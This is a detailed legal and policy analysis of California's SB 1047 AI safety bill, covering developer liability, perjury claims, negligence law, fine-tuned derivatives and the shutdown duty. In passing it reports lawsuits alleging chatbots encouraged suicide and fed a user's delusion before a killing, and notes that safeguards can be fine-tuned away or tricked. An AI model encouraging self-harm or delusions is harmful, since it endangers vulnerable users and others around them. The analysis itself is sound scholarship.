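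Before any harm occurred, the Attorney General could also still demand unredacted copies of the protocol and the audit report. Auditors and operators of computing clusters faced separate fines that didn't depend on harm, capped at $10 million for related violations. For model developers, the August amendments removed most of the financial threat before a disaster but left the state able to intervene.

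### Wiener's letters and the claim about jail

Wiener addressed liability in two public letters. In the earlier one, *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (Wiener, 2024), dated 20 May, he wrote that he had personally rejected "automatic liability for damage caused", a licensing system, and a right for any member of the public to sue. He said developers would not have to reduce risk to zero, and the Attorney General could seek damages only if a model caused catastrophic harm and its developer had failed to take reasonable precautions.

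The bill supports Wiener on automatic liability, but he understated the state's power to sue. In his later letter of 1 July, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) told the two investors that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and "if a catastrophe then occurs". The version of the bill at the time allowed penalties for violations that had harmed nobody. Even the final text did not require a catastrophe, as the $5 million example shows.

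In the same letter, Wiener quoted Y Combinator as writing that, because of the perjury clause, developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". He called this "categorically false". Perjury requires a deliberate lie, so neither a wrong prediction about a model nor harm the model later caused would qualify. Wiener had also written in May that nobody is convicted of perjury "for honest mistakes".

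An executive who honestly certified that testing had found no serious danger of a cyberattack would have made a mistake, not committed a crime, if a user carried out such an attack a year later. The crime would have been to certify this while knowing of a report that showed the danger. Y Combinator's sentence describes the honest executive, so Wiener was right to reject it.

The March version also gave some protection for honest errors. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff, a developer that judged its model safe in good faith but was wrong would still have counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. An unreasonable judgement did not qualify. The July text has no such clause because the bill no longer included the advance judgement of safety that the clause applied to.

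In *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), its 2 August reply to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz made a more careful argument than Y Combinator's. It accepted that he was "generally correct" about perjury, but said California's standard was "willfulness", meaning that a person willingly makes the statement and knows the facts in question. The firm worried that officers would have to swear to things nobody could measure. The July text required them to describe the "nature and magnitude" of the harms a model might reasonably cause, and to assess the risk that their own protocol would fail. The firm predicted that lawyers would tell officers to list every conceivable danger, making the certificates longer and less informative, as it thought had happened with financial disclosures.

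That prediction is plausible. The letter goes too far in suggesting that an officer could be prosecuted for omitting a dire consequence "regardless of likelihood", because an officer who honestly thought a danger too remote to mention would not have known that the certificate was false. The letter also objects that developers would have to swear to their products' risks before selling them. The March version did require a sworn judgement before training, but under the July text, which the firm was citing, developers had up to 30 days after release to submit the first certificate.

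Wiener removed the perjury clause within weeks. The statement of compliance that replaced it still had to come from the chief technology officer or someone more senior, and it covered almost all the same matters, including the chance that the protocol would prove insufficient. Officers would therefore still have had to make the same difficult judgements.

None of LeCun's recorded statements about the bill mentions jail or perjury. The closest he came was recommending a piece by Ng, who had warned of perjury charges, though possibly not in that piece. Y Combinator made the jail claim in its strong form.

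### What legislative staff and Andreessen Horowitz made of civil liability

The staff analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the California Chamber of Commerce on the misuse objection. The Chamber complained that developers might have to answer for "downstream uses over which they have no control", and argued that liability should rest with the user who meant to do harm instead of "automatically defaulting to the developer". It raised this objection to the shutdown duty, and the staff responded by excluding copies outside the developer's control from that duty. They didn't offer a similar exclusion from the duties to assess risks and provide safeguards, which they rewrote to make developers responsible for both their models and the derivatives.

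The staff also had doubts about making the original developer answer for a model after someone else had fine-tuned it with nearly a third as much computing power as the original training. They wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible". They described the developer as "guaranteeing" the model's safety, which overstates a duty of reasonable assurance, but people who supported the bill were aware of the difficulty. Their solution was to let a state office adjust the fine-tuning threshold from 2027.

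Andreessen Horowitz's letter also addresses civil liability. It argues that SB 1047 would add to developers' obligations under existing law, citing the written protocol, the annual reviews and audits, the penalties and the power to order a shutdown. It adds that auditors had no standard measures of AI safety against which to check a company. This is a fair criticism of a law that requires reasonable care, because developers want to know in advance what a court will accept, and in 2024 the science of testing models for dangerous abilities was young. The bill addressed this by referring developers to industry practice and to guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that publishes technical standards, which was still working on its own guidance.

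The firm's description of the remedies is less reliable. It warns that the Attorney General could have a model shut down or deleted, and that start-ups depending on it might suddenly lose access, but it omits the July text's condition that the model must already have caused harm or posed an imminent threat.

It also claims that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. A slightly modified copy did count as a covered model derivative, but the duties in section 22603 fell on developers, and a start-up did not become a developer by making a small change to someone else's model. The original developer remained responsible for taking care over such copies. The definition that Andreessen Horowitz feared would hurt start-ups therefore mainly burdened companies like Meta.

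### Harm done by someone else

Much of section 22603 would make little sense if developers had been responsible only for what they themselves did with a model. Its cybersecurity rules were meant to prevent "misuse". Testing had to account for later modifications, which the bill defines to include the removal of safeguards. Developers had to report safety incidents, including theft or malicious use of a model's weights and unauthorized use of a model to cause critical harm. Together with the ban on shifting liability by contract, these provisions show that Wiener wanted developers to consider what strangers would do with their models, and to pay if they failed to and disaster followed.

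Critics on LeCun's side were right that a developer could have owed damages under the bill for an attack it didn't plan or want, and perhaps didn't know about until it was over. This was true of the July text and remained true after the August amendments, which made such a case harder to win.

But the Chamber's word "automatically" was wrong, and so was Ng's comparison with the manufacturer of a motor that ends up in a bomb. Under SB 1047's standard, the manufacturer would have been liable only if it had neglected a reasonable check on whether its motors could give bombers significant help, and that neglect had contributed to the explosion. For AI developers, the misuse claim is therefore true in a limited form, because the bill covered harm done by other people when the developer's own failure had helped cause it. A developer that had done its work properly would have had a good defence,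 but might have had to present it to a jury that had just heard about $600 million of damage.

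## Whether this liability was new: the bill and existing tort law

Wiener's main reply to fears about liability was that his bill would create less of it than developers already faced under tort law, which lets injured people sue those who harmed them. In his July letter to the two investors, he wrote that any harmed party could already sue the developer of any model, large or small, if the model caused or contributed to the harm. He told Piper in a Vox interview that month that he had made this point to founders, venture capitalists and people at large technology companies and had never heard a rebuttal.

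If he was right, California law already contained much of what LeCun and other opponents of SB 1047 feared from the bill, and Meta had published its Llama models despite that.

| | Negligence law | SB 1047, final text |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Anyone injured by the developer's carelessness | The Attorney General |
| Which developers | All of them | Those that train covered models |
| Harm needed | Any injury or damage to property | The same, or an imminent threat, for a penalty; none for a court order |
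| Where the duty comes from | A general rule that judges apply case by case | Specific duties written into the statute |
| What the developer may owe | Compensation, plus punitive damages in the worst cases | Damages, civil penalties and, in the worst cases, punitive damages |

Wiener was plainly right about who can sue and over which models. He went further in an August Lawfare podcast, *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024), calling existing liability "profoundly broader" than the "extremely narrow" liability in the bill. But SB 1047 would have left private lawsuits in place, so its liability, however narrow, would have added to what developers already faced. Everyone's existing right to sue is also of little use if plaintiffs usually lose.

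Calvin made the same argument from the drafters' side. He told Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the bill used the tort-law term "reasonable care" partly to remind companies of responsibilities they already had. He suspected that software companies drew the wrong lesson from Section 230. Congress used that law to protect websites from liability for users' posts, but judges never made a general exception for harm done by computers.

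In the month Wiener introduced the bill, Semafor's *California leads in US efforts to rein in AI* asked him why companies needed regulation if they were already restricting their models for fear of lawsuits. He answered that some labs took safety less seriously than others and that "you need to have a standard." So even by Wiener's account, existing law left a gap.

### What a victim would have to prove

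A negligence claim in California has four elements: the defendant owed a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the breach caused the harm, and the plaintiff suffered damage that the law compensates. Daily Journal's *Legal liability concerns in artificial intelligence* applies these elements to the design, development and deployment of AI, and adds that the harm must have been a foreseeable result of the developer's conduct. Courts could already hear such claims without SB 1047, as a Lawfare article pointed out while the bill was pending.

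In the previous section's example of an attack on the power grid, the developer had skipped its own tests. A patient at home could die when her ventilator loses power, and her family could sue the developer. Nobody would dispute the damage, but the family would have trouble holding the developer liable because a criminal's act came between the skipped tests and her death.

The family's first obstacle is showing that the developer owed a duty. The California Supreme Court restated in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021) that the general duty of ordinary care doesn't usually require people to protect strangers from someone else's wrongdoing. The usual exceptions are a special relationship, such as a school's with its pupils, and cases where the defendant helped create the danger. The developer would say that the attacker created the danger, and the family would answer that the developer built the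 model and gave the attacker access to it.

Two California cases about vehicles show how a court might choose between them. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), a car owner left the key in the ignition, and a thief took the car and hit a motorcyclist. The state's Supreme Court held that the owner was not liable. A year later, in *Richardson v. Ham*, the same court let people sue a company that had left a bulldozer unsecured overnight, after some drunken men started it and could not stop it. The judges thought a bulldozer was likely to attract meddlers and could do enormous damage in the hands of people who didn't know how to control it. A model that can explain how to bring down a power grid looks more like the bulldozer, although an attacker using the model would know what he was doing, unlike the men in that case.

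A more recent software case, *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), helps developers. A driver using Apple's FaceTime video app crashed into a family's car and killed a five-year-old girl. Her parents argued that Apple should have built in a feature it had patented to stop people using the app while driving. A California appeal court rejected their case, finding that Apple owed the family no duty of care and that its design was too remote from the crash to count as a legal cause. Since Apple was not liable for a driver's carelessness, an AI developer could at least argue that it should not be liable when a user kills someone deliberately.

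To prove breach, the family would need to know what tests the developer ran and what a sensible developer would have run. The company holds most of that information, and in 2024 there were few accepted standards to compare it with.

A criminal act by someone else can break the chain of causation between a defendant's carelessness and the harm, but not if the risk of that kind of crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A locksmith who leaves a customer's door open, for example, is still responsible if a burglar walks in. Developers test whether models can help with cyberattacks because they expect some users to attempt them, so a developer that skipped the test could hardly call an attack unforeseeable. Companies' public statements would also count against them. For example, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom in its letter of 21 August that serious misuse might be only one to three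 years away.

LeCun thought dangers like these were science fiction. A developer would not have had a defence just because it sincerely agreed with him, but a jury might have given weight to a Turing Award winner's testimony that nobody could reasonably have expected such an attack.

Many people who lost money in the blackout would recover nothing. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses near Los Angeles sued over income they lost when a months-long gas leak drove residents out of the neighbourhood. The California Supreme Court rejected their negligence claims because they had suffered no injury to people or property. A restaurant that only lost a week's customers in the blackout would face the same rule. A large part of a $600 million loss could therefore be unrecoverable in private negligence suits, even if the developer had clearly been careless.

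The family's suit could still succeed, but Wiener's phrase "profoundly broader" describes who may sue much more accurately than who would win.

### The rebuttal from Andreessen Horowitz

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) disputed Wiener's argument about existing law in a letter it sent him on 2 August. The firm argued that contracts between developers and users govern most software, and that where a contract exists, courts usually reject negligence claims for purely financial loss. It cited *Sheen v. Wells Fargo Bank* (2022), in which the California Supreme Court held that a homeowner could not sue his bank for negligence in handling his request to change his mortgage.

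That account is sound for cases where a chatbot gives a business customer bad advice and the customer loses money, but it has little bearing on critical harms. The rule in *Sheen* would not stop the ventilator patient's family, because she had no contract with the developer and they are suing over a death.

The firm's argument about timing was stronger. It observed that American law mostly doesn't regulate companies while they research and build software, but applies once a product reaches consumers. It noted that even strict product liability applies only to a company that sells or distributes a defective product. SB 1047's duties would have begun before training and applied even to a developer that never sold its model. A company that skipped every safety test would have broken the law under the bill, even if it hurt nobody and so owed nothing under negligence law.

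Elsewhere in the letter the firm called the bill unnecessary because federal law already makes it a crime to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks. Those laws punish the attacker, but they don't cover a company whose carelessness made the attack easier, which was the conduct Wiener wanted to deter.

### What the bill would have added

The biggest addition for a court would have been a written duty. A developer sued under SB 1047 could not have argued, as Apple did, that it had no duty to consider what users might do to strangers, because the statute would have required it to take reasonable care over that. Anthropic saw this as a benefit, writing that the bill "clarifies existing tort law" to ensure that companies like itself may share responsibility for foreseeable downstream risks. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), supporters said that "reasonable care"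 echoed existing law.

The standard was familiar, but "clarifies" understates what the bill did with it. Before SB 1047, a developer could plausibly hope that a judge would dismiss a case about a third party's crime at the outset. Under the bill, a developer could no longer have hoped for that in any case the Attorney General brought. For a company's lawyers, a statute that settles an open question against their client creates a new liability in practice.

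Public enforcement would also have made a lawsuit more likely. A victim's family needs a law firm willing to spend years and perhaps millions of dollars on an untested claim. The Attorney General has lawyers on salary and could have read the developer's unredacted safety protocol before deciding whether to sue. Anthropic called the power to seek court orders before any harm "a vector for overreach", though it thought the August text was much narrower than earlier versions.

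The bill gave private plaintiffs no right to sue under it, but it would also have helped them in ordinary negligence cases. A victim could have compared the developer's conduct with its published protocol. California's Evidence Code also lets a court presume carelessness when a defendant has broken a safety law, if the breach caused the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent and the victim belongs to the group it was meant to protect. The ventilator patient's family could have tried to use a violation of SB 1047 this way, but they would still have had to prove that the violation caused her death.

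A protocol could also have protected a developer. Anthropic liked that the bill tied liability to the quality of the protocol, since a company that had invested in a good one could show it to the court. Without the bill, a jury would have had much less to guide it in deciding what careful AI development looks like.

Critics described the added exposure in stronger terms. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, a question-and-answer piece published by Andreessen Horowitz, Midha (2024) wrote that the bill would hold developers liable for "the downstream use or modification of their models", in a sentence that did not mention fault. Signatories of R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* said that the limited duty exemption, then still in the bill, would make developers "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models. Neither description fits a standard of reasonable care.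 The critics had a better argument about the cost of litigation, since SB 1047 would have added a well-funded plaintiff and a list of duties to sue over.

Anthropic had wanted the bill to rely more on liability after harm occurred. In its July letter, it said that it did not support SB 1047 "in its current form". The LessWrong discussion *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments* quotes a passage urging lawmakers to stop deciding in advance what measures companies should take and to focus on "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes". Liability, which LeCun's side treated as the threat, was thus the acceptable part of the bill to Anthropic, one of the few leading developers to engage with the text in detail.

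### Weil's case for strict liability

Some legal scholars thought the bill was too lenient on developers. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (May 2024), Weil, who teaches tort law at Touro University in New York, called the bill's precautions reasonable but argued that developers should also be strictly liable for the harm their most advanced models cause. He reasoned that nobody knew how to make such systems reliably safe, so a company could follow every known safety practice and still release a system that caused a catastrophe.

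Under a fault standard, that company pays nothing. The Attorney General would have to show that its safety plan fell short, which is very hard if nobody had thought of a better plan at the time. Weil wanted developers to ask what would actually make a model safe, and he feared that SB 1047 would lead them to focus on formal compliance instead. In the grid example, the careful developer owes no damages under the bill but would owe the full $600 million under Weil's rule.

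Weil based his proposal on an old doctrine about abnormally dangerous activities, which makes companies that blast rock or spray crops from the air pay for the damage even if they were careful. For the doctrine to apply, the activity must be uncommon and must carry a "highly significant risk" of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Training a model with more than 10^26 operations was certainly uncommon in 2024. The second condition is harder to meet. Weil thought systems that could plausibly cause more than $500 million of damage obviously met it, but a plausible disaster can still be unlikely, and the bill selected models by size and cost, whether or not they were dangerous.

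Weil also saw that strict liability alone would not be enough. A large enough disaster would bankrupt the developer before it paid for all the harm, which weakens the deterrent. He proposed compulsory insurance, which would give an insurer a reason to check the developer's work, and larger punitive damages when a model caused a smaller harm that suggested a catastrophe had been reasonably likely. He also wanted civil penalties to depend on a model's risk rather than its training cost.

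He replied to the objection that this would stifle innovation by arguing that if a model does more good than harm, building it should be profitable even for a company that pays for the harm. This assumes that the developer collects most of the good. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence partly because it accounts better for benefits to other people. This matters a great deal for a model that anyone can download for free, because hospitals, start-ups and students get most of the benefit, while under strict liability the developer would have to pay for all the damage from a disaster.

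Wiener had ruled out automatic liability in his May letter, and he acknowledged to Piper that strict liability was the rule for most product liability. Calvin told Rodriguez that the bill was modest partly because it left out strict liability. LeCun's claims make more sense as objections to Weil's proposal than to Wiener's bill.

### Ng's electric motor

LeCun endorsed Ng's argument in general terms when he recommended Ng's criticism of the bill in July. Ng argued by analogy with electric motors, which can go into a blender, an electric car, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law made motor manufacturers liable whenever anyone used a motor to do harm, he wrote in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful. He argued that this might mean fewer bombs, but would also mean no blenders or dialysis machines.

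He concluded from this that regulators should deal with applications rather than technologies. In his view, an application such as a blender can be safe or unsafe, but a technology such as a motor cannot, because nobody can tell from looking at a motor whether the blender around it will cut someone's hand. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) made the same complaint in August, that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse".

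Ng was roughly right about the law on actual motors. A company that makes a component that isn't defective is generally not liable because someone else built a dangerous product with it. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the California Supreme Court refused to hold makers of valves and pumps used on Navy ships liable for asbestos in parts that other companies had supplied. The two main exceptions are when the component itself was defective and the defect caused the harm, and when the maker took a substantial part in building the component into the finished product and that made the product defective.

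Piper raised a version of the analogy with Wiener, saying that critics compared the bill to making engine makers liable for car accidents. "And they are," Wiener answered. He said that a person injured in a crash can sue the engine's maker if the engine's design contributed to the crash, but would have to prove negligence. He was too cautious about that requirement, because California's product liability rules often let people recover for a defective engine without proving negligence.

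His answer works for accidents, such as an engine failing on the motorway, because the engine is defective. It doesn't quite address Ng's example, because the motor in the bomb works perfectly. Anyone who wants to hold a developer liable for a bomb has to explain what was wrong with the model.

Under SB 1047, a developer would have been at fault for releasing, without reasonable safeguards, a model that could give a criminal significant help he could not easily have found elsewhere. A motor doesn't provide that kind of help, because any other motor would do as well and the bomb-maker still needs to know how to build a bomb. A sufficiently advanced model might supply that knowledge, which is usually the hardest part to get. A developer can also train a model to refuse to help build bombs, whereas a manufacturer cannot make a motor that works in a blender but not in a bomb.

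Ng answered the point about refusals by writing that there was no known way to stop people from fine-tuning an open model until it no longer refuses, and that users had tricked even closed models into giving harmful answers. He was right, and this is the best part of his case, because it means that even a careful developer can't guarantee that a model won't give harmful answers. But reasonable care doesn't require a guarantee. If no reasonable safeguard would have worked, the remaining question is whether releasing such a dangerous model was reasonable at all. Ng's analogy to motors doesn't help answer that question, because it has never come up for motors.

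The line between technology and application is also less settled in law than he suggested. Negligence law has no rule that exempts general-purpose tools, and *Richardson v. Ham* concerned such a tool. When Frazier and colleagues discussed the objection on the Lawfare podcast, Wiener said that regulating the technology and regulating its applications were "not mutually exclusive". He argued that the state could punish someone who used a model to attack the grid and also expect the developer to make such an attack harder, if it reasonably could. He added that some people who wanted lawmakers to regulate applications were also opposing the bills that did so.

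### Lawsuits and statutes since 2024

Events since the veto have supported Wiener's claim that people could already sue AI developers. According to Ramakrishnan, state and federal courts have begun to consider the first major batch of tort suits about general-purpose models. Most of the early suits concern people who harmed themselves.

The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother in Florida sued the company behind Character.AI, a service on which people talk to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to go ahead, including negligence and product liability. The judge also refused to dismiss a claim against Google as a component maker, because the mother had plausibly alleged that Google took a substantial part in integrating its models into the service. This applied the second exception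 to the rule protecting component makers to an AI model. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the companies were liable.

*Garcia* supports Wiener's position more than Ng's, but it wouldn't worry a company that only publishes model weights. The case involved Google's allegedly close relationship with the business that used its technology, and Meta has no such relationship with a stranger who downloads Llama.

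In California, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the family of Zane Shamblin filed a similar suit in November. A December suit is closer to the dispute over SB 1047. The estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in San Francisco. The estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusion that she was plotting against him.

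In the Adams case, the victim never used the product, and someone else committed the killing. The estate argues that the chatbot encouraged the killer over many conversations on a service that OpenAI ran and could monitor. Victims would have a harder case against a developer if a criminal had sought help with an attack from a modified copy of its model on his own computer. A victory for the Adams estate would make courts considerably more likely to hold developers responsible for crimes against people who never used their products, but it would not settle whether a company that gave its model away is liable for what a stranger does with it.

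California's Assembly Bill 316, which Newsom signed in October 2025, has since January 2026 prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit on the ground that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. The law therefore matters when a model acts by itself, but has little effect when a developer blames a human attacker. It applies to models of every size, with no cost threshold, so in that respect it is broader than SB 1047, as Wiener said tort law already was.

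Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers over defects. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from some suits over mistakes made when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, provided the developers publish technical information about those systems. Congress passed neither in 2025. The RISE Act would not have given LeCun's side what it wanted in 2024, because its protection would not cover harm caused by terrorists using a model.

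Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main body of law for AI developers, but he thinks courts need to develop it. He would let victims recover for some economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. He would also let a case reach the jury without further proof of carelessness when a model's behavior closely resembles an intentional tort or a crime. These are proposals for changing the law, so victims cannot count on such help now.

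Ramakrishnan also points out that relying on lawsuits alone can discourage developers from looking hard for dangers in their models, because a plaintiff can later use the resulting documents against them. He concludes that governments or independent experts must make sure that developers investigate. SB 1047 would have partly done this by requiring tests, records and outside audits, so that a company could not protect itself by failing to investigate.

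The cases and statutes since 2024 support the point Wiener argued most often, that AI developers face negligence suits even without SB 1047. Private citizens have brought such suits over harms far smaller than a catastrophe. There is less support for his suggestion that the bill added almost nothing, because the early suits mostly concern chatbots that companies run themselves. A statutory duty enforced by the Attorney General would have added substantially to the law on crimes committed with a copy of a model that the developer no longer controls.

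## Open-weight models: modified copies and the shutdown duty

LeCun's claim that SB 1047 would "essentially kill open source AI" depends on what the bill would have required of a company after other people had downloaded its model. The two most important provisions set the point at which the maker of a modified copy took over responsibility from the original developer, and required developers to be able to shut their models down. Wiener amended both in the summer of 2024, removing almost everything critics had feared in the shutdown duty but leaving original developers responsible for most modified copies.

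### Who answered for a modified copy

As introduced in February 2024, SB 1047 defined a "derivative model" as any copy of a model, modified or not, or any combination of a model with other software. The definition excluded only "an entirely independently trained" model. The bill's main duties applied to developers of covered models that were not derivatives, so fine-tuning a model could not transfer those duties to someone else. If a rival had downloaded a Llama model large enough to be covered and spent a billion dollars training it further, the duties would have stayed with Meta.

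Under the California Legislature's text of 16 April, the original developer of a model without a limited duty exemption needed reasonable safeguards to prevent people from causing critical harm with a derivative, and from using the model to create a derivative that caused such harm. The developer also had to set "reasonable requirements" for people who built on its model, which in practice would have meant licence terms. These can influence a hospital or a start-up, but they are unlikely to stop someone planning mass murder.

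Wiener first limited this responsibility on 5 June. Under the bill's text of that date, a model no longer counted as a derivative once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original. Mowshowitz, who disliked most of the June amendments, discussed this one under the heading "The Big Fix". He wanted only a small clarification that "fine tuning" included further training of the kind used to build the original model.

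The 25 percent rule left a gap because the June text didn't specify whether the operations used to train the original model counted towards the 10^26 that would make a fine-tuned model a covered model. If they didn't, a heavily fine-tuned model could have been neither a derivative nor a covered model, and nobody would have had any duty under the bill for it.

The Assembly privacy committee closed the gap on 20 June by replacing the percentage with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least that many operations created a new covered model and became its developer. A copy fine-tuned with fewer remained a derivative of the original. The bill's 3 July text, which was current when LeCun wrote that the bill would kill open source, kept this rule.

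In August Wiener added a cost test, so that a fine-tuned copy became a new covered model only if the fine-tuning also cost more than $10 million. He presented this as protection for start-ups that fine-tune open models, and promised that anyone who spent less would have no obligations under the bill. That was accurate, but practically everyone who spent less was already exempt, because reaching the existing threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations cost far more than $10 million in 2024. The test mattered more for later years, when computing would be cheaper and the state could have lowered that threshold.

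Public explanations of the bill often gave only the dollar figure. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, in what he calls a simplified summary, gives the test for fine-tuners as $10 million or more of their own computing power. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047* (2024), a short guide from a group that supported the bill, gives both conditions. The difference matters when working out who was responsible for a particular copy.

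### Two copies of a $150 million model

Suppose a company spends $150 million on the computing power to train a covered model, then publishes its weights. One group fine-tunes a copy for $50,000, and another spends $12 million. To compare these amounts with the bill's thresholds, we can assume that computing costs $1 per 10^18 operations. At that price, 10^26 operations cost $100 million, so the bill's two thresholds for a new model coincide. Real prices in 2024 were, if anything, higher.

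At that price, the company used 1.5 × 10^26 operations, the small group used 5 × 10^22 and the larger group used 1.2 × 10^25. The larger group meets the $10 million test but used only 40 percent of the computing power the other test requires, so its copy is still a derivative and the original developer owes the duty of care over it. At the same price, the group would have to spend $30 million to become a developer. Its $12 million would be enough only if computing cost 40 cents or less per 10^18 operations.

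| Version (2024) | Who owes the duty over the $50,000 copy | Who owes the duty over the $12 million copy |
|---|---|---|
| February to May | Original developer | Original developer |
| 5 June | Original developer | Original developer, since 8 percent is below the 25 percent limit |
| 20 June and 3 July | Original developer | Original developer at $1 per 10^18 operations; the group itself at 40 cents |
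| Final text | Original developer, very probably | Original developer at $1 per 10^18 operations; the group itself at 40 cents |

Even at the lower price, the original developer would have had some obligation relating to the $12 million copy, because its safety protocol had to explain how its tests dealt with the possibility that someone would use its model to create another covered model that was dangerous.

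The table includes the words "very probably" because of what looks like a drafting mistake in the bill. Under the final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a fine-tuned copy counts as a "covered model derivative" if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes the $50,000 copy and nearly every other fine-tuned copy anyone would make. The drafters can hardly have intended that, since a person who wants to remove a model's safeguards will normally do it cheaply. They may have put the new dollar figure in one place too many. The clause also confused lawyers. The legal blog Inside Global Tech describes it as covering copies fine-tuned with "at least" 3 × 10^25 operations, although the bill's words are "not exceeding".

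The original developer could have tried to use this mistake in court but would probably have failed, because its duties also applied to the model it had published. The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk would still have applied, and a model that anyone can turn into a weapons adviser for $50,000 arguably itself enables the harm. The duty to test for later modifications applied however little those modifications cost. Many cheap copies would also have met another part of the definition, because their makers had combined them with other software. The bill also required courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes.

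Neither group in the example would have had safety duties under the bill at 2024 prices. Ordinary negligence law and criminal law would still have applied to both.

This is the best support for LeCun's claim in the bill's text, and it survived every amendment. A company that published a covered model had to take care over copies it could not see, even those that strangers had modified for $50,000. Supporters of the bill had a reasonable defence of the rule. The $50,000 group contributes only about one in 3,000 of the operations used to train its copy, so almost everything the copy can do comes from the original training. A group that small could not test for catastrophic risks, and if responsibility had passed to it, a developer could have escaped its own duties by waiting for someone else to remove the safeguards. This defence explains why the duty belonged with the original developer, but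 a company might still have decided not to publish because of that duty.

### The shutdown duty

The February text defined a "full shutdown" as stopping a covered model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer "within custody, control, or possession of a person". A developer had to be able to do this before it started training, unless its model was exempt.

The words "a person" were ambiguous. If they meant the developer, the duty covered only machines the developer owned or rented. But the bill defined "person" to include any individual or company, so the phrase could also have meant anyone who had a copy. A developer cannot switch off a model on a stranger's computer unless it builds in a remote control, and a stranger who has the weights can run them without it. Under the broader reading, no company could have published a covered model unless it had an exemption. Critics who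 warned in the spring that the bill might ban large open models had a fair point about its wording.

The 5 June amendments dealt with most of this. They limited the shutdown duty to computers held by the original developer or by the operator of a large computing cluster. They also exempted models obtained under a licence that was neither discretionary nor separately negotiated. Open licences generally meet that condition because anyone who accepts the terms may have the model. Meta's Llama licence met it for nearly everyone, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for permission.

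Two weeks later the Assembly privacy committee rewrote the definition again. A full shutdown now meant stopping a covered model's training, "a covered model" itself, or "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". The committee's staff wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy", because downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". The text did not quite guarantee this, because the condition about control applied only to derivatives and the exception for open licences had disappeared. A cautious lawyer could have argued that an unmodified copy of Llama on a stranger's computer was still "a covered model" that Meta had to be able to stop.

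That argument was weak because the same text classed every unmodified copy as a derivative, so the condition about control applied to downloaded copies. Wiener settled the matter in August, and the bill's final text limits the shutdown duty to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer".

The bill also required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines on which a customer trained or ran its models, if that customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. This rule could have affected a business running a downloaded model, but only if it rented computing power on an enormous scale. The final bill did not require a way to shut down an ordinary user's copy of an open model.

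### Li's objection in August

Wiener had narrowed the shutdown duty two months before Fei-Fei Li attacked the bill in Fortune on 6 August, but Li, one of the critics Lovely corrected on this point, still relied on the old reading. She argued that the bill would require a kill switch in every model above a certain size, and that programmers would hesitate to build on something that might later be deleted.

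Neither of the passages Li could have cited from the July text really supports her. One is the loose phrase, and the other let courts order a developer to delete a model after harm or an imminent threat. A court order against Meta would have bound Meta without erasing copies from the computers of people who had done nothing wrong.

Li's other objections don't depend on the kill switch. She complained that the bill would hold the original developer liable when someone misused its model, and argued that no developer can predict every use. Reasonable care doesn't require developers to predict every use, but she was right that the original developer could remain responsible after a stranger had changed the model. Her article would have been stronger if she had left out the kill switch and explained the rules on fine-tuning. She also warned of damage to universities, but that would have depended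 on whether companies stopped publishing their models.

### What the AI Alliance asked for

By August Wiener had accepted the AI Alliance's proposed limit, to situations developers control, for some duties and refused it for others.

| Duty in the final text | Does it extend to copies that strangers hold? |
|---|---|
| Be able to shut the model down | No |
| Protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification | No |
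| Report safety incidents | Probably not |
| Test how modifications could make the model dangerous | Yes |
| Take reasonable care to provide safeguards before release | Yes |
| Take reasonable care to make harm traceable to the model | Yes, as far as reasonably possible |
| Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes |

Before releasing a model, the developer must consider what other people will do with it, but the duties that continue after release mostly cover only copies on the developer's own machines. This makes some sense, because a company has full control over whether to publish a model, even if it has none afterwards.

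The Alliance would still have been dissatisfied, because the duties before release are the ones that could lead a company to keep its weights private. Meta, a founder of the Alliance, told lawmakers that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses". The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes this from a letter by Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, who also complained that the bill relied on "standards that do not exist".

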